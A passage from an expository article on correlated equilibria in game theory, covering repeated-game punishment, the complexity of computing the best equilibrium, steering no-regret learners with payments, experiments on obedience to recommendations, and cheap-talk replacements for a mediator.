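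A mediator can combine uncertainty about the other driver's move with the threat of future punishment. With δ = 0.1, for example, it can recommend that both drivers swerve 46% of the time and that each driver dare alone 27% of the time. A driver told to swerve would gain 0.26 on average by daring, but would lose future payoffs worth 0.27. Welfare is 6.92 per round, compared with the 6.67 a mediator can achieve when the game is played only once.

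### Actions that are hard to observe

Punishment also requires players to notice offences. Suppose the drivers' only information about past rounds comes from a public camera that catches a driver who dares with probability m. The expected future loss from daring falls to 3mδ/(1 − δ), so swerving every round requires

δ ≥ 1/(1 + 3m).

If the camera catches one offence in ten, δ must be at least 0.77 instead of 0.25. If it also flags innocent drivers, the drivers will sometimes carry out punishments even though both obeyed, and each round of punishment yields a total payoff of 6 instead of 8.

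When deviations are hard enough to detect relative to the players' patience, every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game stays close to a correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game. In Chicken, the total payoff then cannot be much above 20/3 per round. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg also cite Awaya and Krishna, who identify conditions under which coarse correlated equilibria approximate repeated play.

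### Punishments that need a shared secret

With three or more players, a gap can remain no matter how patient the players are. Suppose the game between the thief and the two guards repeats forever and everyone sees all past moves. The thief gains 3 from a robbery, and each guard loses 3. A thief who is caught then loses 8, for a net loss of 5.

Without a private channel, the guards must randomise independently, because the thief has seen everything they could use to coordinate. As in the one-off game, at least one road then has a capture probability of at most 1/4, so the thief can average at least 3 − 8/4 = 1 per round. An escape gives the thief 3, so in any Nash equilibrium the thief must escape in at least a third of rounds on average. Each escape has a total payoff of −3, so the average total payoff is at most −1 per round. Patient players can get as close to −1 as they like, but a mediator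 who secretly sends both guards to the same road deters every robbery, for a total of 0.

Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, notes that the lower limit on a player's payoff no longer holds when the other players can act on correlated private information. Those players can sometimes obtain such information without a mediator. Halpern and colleagues show how punishers can do so with encryption, assuming that players have limited computing power. After an offence, the punishers agree on a secret random number by encoding messages in their visible moves, then use it to generate matching choices that look random to the offender. The guards could coordinate this way through their choice of roads to block, provided the thief cannot break the code.

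Poor observation by the offender can have the same effect. *When is the individually rational payoff in a repeated game equal to the minmax payoff?*, by Gossner and Hörner, studies when imperfect monitoring lets players push an opponent's payoff below the level that independent punishers could reach. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017) analyses a team that repeatedly plays against a single opponent who receives only imperfect signals of its moves. The team can use whatever the opponent fails to see of its past moves as a shared secret for coordinating later ones. If the thief could not always see which roads the guards had blocked, the guards could use their past choices to decide where to meet next.

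## Finding and reaching the best correlated equilibrium

To raise total payoff, a mediator must find a better equilibrium and get the players to play it. Even a mediator who knows every payoff may be unable to compute the best equilibrium. Players who learn from experience may settle on a worse equilibrium, and people may distrust advice that would benefit them.

### Computing the best plan

In a one-shot game given as a table, the best correlated equilibrium is the solution of a linear program, as in Chicken. For two players with 100 actions each, the program has 10,000 probabilities and 19,800 incentive constraints. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the program's size.

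Finding the best Nash equilibrium is harder. Gilboa and Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard even with two players, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The hard part is choosing which actions each player uses. Once these are fixed, the rest of a two-player problem is linear, but with 100 actions each there are about 10⁶⁰ combinations. With three or more players, the indifference conditions contain products of the opponents' probabilities, and the problem is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

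Game trees change this order. Cheval and colleagues combine their own results with earlier ones to show how hard it is to decide whether some equilibrium reaches a given welfare:

| Concept | Tree with two players and no chance moves | Tree with any number of players and chance moves |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | NP-complete | as hard as polynomial equations |
| NFCE | NP-hard | PSPACE-hard |
| EFCE | polynomial | NP-complete |
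| EFCCE and NFCCE | polynomial | NP-complete |
| AFCE | NP-complete | NP-complete |

An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem whose proposed solutions are easy to check. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Those problems include everything in NP and solving the polynomial equations. In large trees, the best NFCE is therefore at least as hard to find as the best Nash equilibrium, and probably harder.

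### Why trees reverse the order

A player with 30 information sets and two actions at each has more than a billion plans, so a linear program with one probability for every joint plan would be enormous. Nash equilibria avoid this problem because, as Kuhn proved in 1953, a player with perfect recall loses nothing by randomising separately at each information set. One probability per action therefore describes the whole strategy.

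In an NFCE, by contrast, a player receives all their instructions at once, and the instructions for different information sets can depend on one another. Even an instruction for a position the player never reaches can reveal something about the other players' plans. The mediator therefore has to control the probabilities of entire plans.

Cheval and colleagues use this to construct small games whose best NFCE needs an exponential number of plans. One player assigns "true" or "false" to each of n variables, and chance selects a single test. In some tests, a second player can bet on the value of one variable at even odds or decline, and the mediator's goal requires that they always decline. In other tests, the second player has to repeat the values of earlier variables. In an NFCE, the second player hears the instructions for all these tests before play, so they know every earlier value when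 deciding whether to bet. They will decline only if the next value is still equally likely to be true or false. Because this holds for every variable, the mediator must use all 2ⁿ assignments equally often.

Another test checks whether the assignment satisfies a given logical formula, so the mediator can reach the goal only if every possible assignment satisfies it. Removing the bets for some variables lets the mediator choose their values based on those of earlier variables, which makes the problem PSPACE-hard.

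In an EFCE of the same game, a player who reaches a bet hears only "decline" and learns nothing about earlier values. By direct reasoning, using two opposite truth assignments half the time each makes every bet fair. If both satisfy the formula, the mediator needs only these two.

This kind of saving is possible in every tree. Cheval and colleagues show that the payoffs and incentive constraints of an EFCE depend on only a polynomial number of probabilities. Carathéodory's theorem implies that a lottery over a short list of joint plans can reproduce all of these probabilities. Finding the right list can be hard, but once it is given, a linear program finds the weights, so a proposed solution is easy to check.

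Von Stengel and Forges showed that no such search is necessary in two-player games without chance moves. The mediator can work with the probabilities of pairs of moves, using a polynomial number of constraints to make them consistent. The versions of Battleship and Sheriff described earlier are games of this kind.

Chance moves break this method because probabilities that look consistent for every pair may not come from any joint plan. Suppose chance independently shows each of two players a red or blue light, and each then says "yes" or "no" without seeing the other's light. Both get 1 if their answers match, except that after two blue lights the answers must differ. For each combination of lights, some pair of answers wins, so a calculation that checked only pairs of moves would give a welfare of 2. But no joint plan wins in all four cases, because if the answers match in the other three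 cases, they also match after two blue lights. The best possible welfare is therefore 1.5.

Farina and Sandholm showed in 2020 that the method still works for two players if all chance moves are public. Several questions about NFCE remain open. The PSPACE-hardness proof requires chance moves and a number of players that can grow with the game. Cheval and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that the proof also covers games without chance moves. Nobody knows whether even one NFCE of a game tree can be found in polynomial time, although an EFCE can.

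### Learners reach the set, but not its best point

Players can reach correlated equilibria without a mediator who solves a linear program. A player's regret is the extra payoff they would have earned by playing the best single action in every past round, with the other players' moves unchanged. Several simple learning rules bring average regret towards zero. One, called multiplicative weights, gives each action a weight and raises the weights of actions that would have earned more.

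If every player's average regret tends to zero, the record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. This is because picking a past round at random is like a mediator drawing a joint action, and a coarse correlated equilibrium requires that no fixed action would have given a player a higher average payoff. Play leads to correlated equilibria if the players' rules meet a stricter standard, under which no player would gain by replacing one action with another whenever they used it.

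These conditions do not favour the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In Chicken with payoffs of 4, 5, 1 and 0, two drivers who play the same pure equilibrium forever have no regret, and welfare is 6. They also have no regret if they repeat a three-round cycle. In the first round, driver 1 dares and driver 2 swerves. In the other two, driver 1 swerves and driver 2 tosses a coin to choose between daring and swerving. On average this reproduces the three-card lottery, with a welfare of 20/3.

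The equilibrium that learners reach can depend on where they start. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a version of Stag Hunt, a game in which two players do best by hunting a stag together but can each hunt a hare more safely. The players converged to the worse equilibrium from three of the four starting points.

A better learning rule cannot solve this problem in general, because in games with many players even one outcome with a high total payoff may be hard to find. Barman and Ligett (2015) proved in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* that, for games with short descriptions but exponentially large payoff tables, it is NP-hard to find any coarse correlated equilibrium with a higher total payoff than the worst one.

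Their proof starts with a game in which it is hard to tell whether any outcome has a total of at least some target. It divides each outcome's total equally among the players and gives everyone an extra action, "opt out". With ten players and a target of 100, the payoffs could be:

- If nobody opts out, each player gets a tenth of the original total.
- If exactly one player opts out, that player gets 10 and the others get 0.
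- If two or more opt out, each of them gets 1 and the others get 0.

Everyone opting out is a Nash equilibrium with a total of 10, and no coarse correlated equilibrium has a lower total because each player can guarantee 1 by opting out. If some original outcome reaches 100, the outcome with the highest total is also a Nash equilibrium, since each player gets at least 10 and could get only 10 by opting out. If no outcome reaches 100, at least one player in every original outcome gets less than 10 and would rather opt out. No lottery that includes such outcomes is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and all other outcomes have a total of at most 10. Finding an equilibrium with a total above 10 would therefore show whether any original outcome reaches 100.

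The problem is still hard for approximate equilibria and for potential games. But Barman and Ligett also give a fast method for finding a nearly best approximate correlated equilibrium in aggregative games, such as Cournot competition, where each player's payoff depends only on their own action and a short summary of everyone's actions.

Two-player games given as tables avoid this obstacle, because a linear program finds the best correlated equilibrium. Learners may still need many rounds to reproduce it. The two players randomise independently in each round, so their record after T rounds is an average of T pairs of independently played mixed strategies. Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024), in *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning*, studied how large T must be when each player has n actions.

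With T = 1, the best such average is the best Nash equilibrium, which is hard to find. With T = n, an average can reproduce any joint distribution by giving each of player 1's actions its own round and weighting the rounds suitably, as in the cycle for Chicken. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the problem stays hard until T is nearly n. If T grows more slowly than n, for example in proportion to n⁰·⁹⁹, finding a nearly best average is NP-hard at high precision. This is because a solution would give a clique, a group of mutually connected points in a network, at least 1/(2T) times as large as the largest one, and finding such a clique is NP-hard.

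The result holds even if the players know the whole game and coordinate their learning, and even if they seek only some fixed fraction of the best welfare. Anagnostides and colleagues show that the problem still takes more than polynomial time at lower precision if a standard conjecture about finding hidden cliques in random networks is true.

### Steering learners with payments

A mediator who can pay the players has more influence than one who only gives advice. Zhang and colleagues study how little such a mediator can spend and still steer learning players to a chosen equilibrium. They assume only that each player's average regret, counting any payments, tends to zero.

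Suppose the target is a pure Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game with payoffs between 0 and 1. In each round, the mediator pays each player who plays their target action a small bonus α, plus 1 if anyone else deviates. The target action is then better than any other by at least α. If everyone else plays their target action, it is already a best response, and if someone deviates, the extra 1 covers the most the player could lose by playing it.

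The mediator rarely pays this compensation. Every departure from the target adds at least α to a player's regret, so if average regret is 0.0001 and α is 0.01, each player departs in at most 1% of rounds. With two players, the average payment per player is then at most about 0.02. With a suitable α, the average payment and the share of rounds with departures both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds.

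Total spending must still grow without limit. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a game that has a good and a bad equilibrium. Players can stay in the bad one except in rounds when the mediator's payments would give them a reason to leave. A fixed budget pays for only a limited number of those rounds, too few to affect average regret in the long run.

Payments alone cannot always steer players to a mixed equilibrium. But if the mediator also gives private recommendations, "obey" becomes an ordinary strategy, and the mediator can steer players towards obeying any correlated equilibrium or EFCE. In *Coordination via correlation*, Duffy, Lai and Lim point out that a correlation device adds equilibria and so makes it harder for players to coordinate on one. Steering players towards a particular equilibrium also addresses this problem.

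Steering is harder in a game tree if the mediator sees only the moves that players make. To draw players away from a bad equilibrium without paying them in the good one, the mediator may have to offer large rewards at positions that players rarely reach. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed cap on payments per round works for every tree. If the cap can grow with the number of rounds T, steering succeeds, but the average payment and the average departure from the target equilibrium shrink only in proportion to T^(−1/8).

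*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) drops the assumption that the mediator knows the players' payoffs. The mediator instead learns the players' preferences by offering payments. To measure how much a player prefers another action to action a, it pays the player for choosing a and observes whether they choose it at least three quarters of the time, at most one quarter, or somewhere in between. It tests two payment levels at a time, gradually narrowing the range of possible values for the strength of that preference. Meanwhile, it pays the other players enough to keep their behaviour nearly fixed.

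In the full method, the mediator uses about T^(3/4) of T rounds for these tests and the rest for steering, and improves its recommendations throughout. Its goal can be total payoff or anything else that depends on how the game ends. Yorulmaz and Başar prove that the gap between the mediator's result and the best EFCE for that goal shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/4), as does the players' departure from its instructions. Average payments shrink in proportion to T^(−1/8).

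These guarantees take effect slowly. With two players and T = 100 million, the formula for the largest payment gives 160 per round, in a game whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The mediator would owe this only when one player obeyed and the other did not. The number of preference tests can also grow exponentially with the size of the tree. Finally, the players must learn separately in each situation the mediator labels as different and have low regret in every one, a stronger assumption than low regret overall.

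Yorulmaz and Başar ran 20 simulations of Stag Hunt and 10 of two-player Kuhn poker. In Stag Hunt, the simulated players soon followed the recommendations, but the recommendations took longer to settle on hunting the stag together. In Kuhn poker, the shortfall, the departures and the average payments all fell over 50,000 rounds. Neither game tests whether steering can capture a welfare gain from correlation, because the best outcome of Stag Hunt is already a Nash equilibrium and standard Kuhn poker is zero-sum.

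### What people do with recommendations

People sometimes ignore private advice even when each of them would gain by following it. In *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, subjects followed about 80% of recommendations, and Cason and Sharma also tested why they disobeyed the rest. When subjects played against robots that always obeyed, they followed the correlated equilibrium. They still did so when other people received the robots' earnings, so concern about an opponent's payoff does not explain why subjects disobeyed when they had human opponents. They apparently doubted that other people would obey.

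That doubt can be self-fulfilling. In the three-card lottery, a driver told to swerve does equally well by swerving or daring if the other driver always obeys. If the other driver sometimes swerves when told to dare, daring becomes the better choice.

Even modest disobedience can eliminate the gain over the best Nash equilibrium. Suppose each driver independently disobeys a share d of recommendations, whatever the recommendation is. By direct calculation, welfare under the three-card lottery is

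(20 − 12d + 4d²)/3.

If the drivers obey 80% of the time, this is 5.92, well above the mixed equilibrium's 5 but slightly below a pure equilibrium's 6. They must obey at least 82% of the time to match the pure equilibrium.

Duffy and Feltovich's game, with payoffs of 7, 9, 3 and 0, leaves less room for disobedience. They found that without recommendations, subjects played very close to the mixed Nash equilibrium, which gives each player 5.4. The private lottery with equal thirds would give each player 6.33 if both always obeyed, compared with 6 for a fair alternation between the pure equilibria. By the same kind of calculation, players need to obey about 74% of the time to match the mixed equilibrium, and 91% to match the alternation.

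The average total payoff can be roughly estimated from the obedience rates that Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues measured in their 2024 experiment. If the two players disobeyed independently, the average total would have been 24.9 with private advice, with crashes in about 13% of rounds, and 26.0 with public advice. Both estimated totals are below that of every Nash equilibrium of the game, since the mixed equilibrium gives 26.5 and the pure equilibria give 28. However, even full obedience could only have matched the pure equilibria in this game.

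People may also decline to commit in advance. Georgalos, Ray and Sen Gupta (2020) offered subjects a coarse correlated equilibrium that paid more on average than the game's only Nash equilibrium. Most subjects rejected it and played the Nash equilibrium. When they faced the same choice as a lottery against a certain payoff, with no other player involved, they tended to choose the lottery. As in Cason and Sharma's experiment, the obstacle seems to have been uncertainty about the other player.

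Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2022) tested whether correlation can emerge without a mediator when people adapt to one another. In Chicken, average play was close to a pure Nash equilibrium in some treatments, and players colluded in others. In a second game, which has a single Nash equilibrium, average play came close to a correlated equilibrium with a higher total payoff. Rudov and colleagues cite this study, along with experiments on voting, bargaining and auctions, as evidence that correlated equilibria matter in practice. Together, the experiments show that people can achieve such gains, but not that private advice reliably produces them.

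### Replacing the mediator with conversation

Players who do not trust any mediator might try to produce the recommendations themselves by talking before the game. With two players, plain conversation is not enough, because both hear everything said. It works like a public signal and cannot raise welfare in Chicken above 6.

Sealed envelopes can solve this problem. Driver 1 prepares a pair of envelopes for each of the mediator's three cards, with one driver's recommendation in each envelope, and shuffles the pairs. Driver 2 shuffles them again out of driver 1's sight, picks a pair and hands over driver 1's envelope unopened. They destroy the other two pairs, and each driver opens only their own envelope.

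Driver 1 could cheat by writing "swerve" in all of driver 2's envelopes. To prevent this, driver 1 can prepare two complete sets, and driver 2 can open one at random to check it. If that set is rigged, they play the equilibrium in which only driver 2 dares, so driver 1 gets 1. Cheating then gives driver 1 at most (5 + 1)/2 = 3 on average, less than the 10/3 driver 1 gets by being honest. Ben-Porath (1998) studied how two players can use physical devices like these in place of a mediator. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000) replaced the devices with encrypted messages, which work if neither player has enough computing power to break the code.

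With more than two players, some can talk without the others hearing, so conversation alone can create private information. Bárány (1992) proved that four or more players can reproduce any correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities through private messages, provided they can check earlier messages if someone alleges cheating.

A simpler case shows why that check matters. Suppose two passengers, each of whom may favour one of the drivers, replace the mediator. Each picks 1, 2 or 3 at random, and they reveal their numbers simultaneously. The sum determines the card, so neither can bias the draw alone. Both passengers then tell each driver that driver's recommendation. If one passenger lies, the driver hears two different recommendations and can ask for a new draw. But a driver who has heard "swerve" from both passengers expects a payoff of 2.5 from obeying and 10/3 from a new draw,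 and so would falsely report a mismatch. A record of the messages removes this temptation because it lets the others punish a false report.

Bárány's protocol is more complicated because all four players may have moves in the game, so none of them must learn the whole plan. Gerardi (2004) showed that with five or more players, conversation can work without a record of earlier messages. His protocols also satisfy sequential equilibrium, so they do not depend on threats that nobody would carry out.
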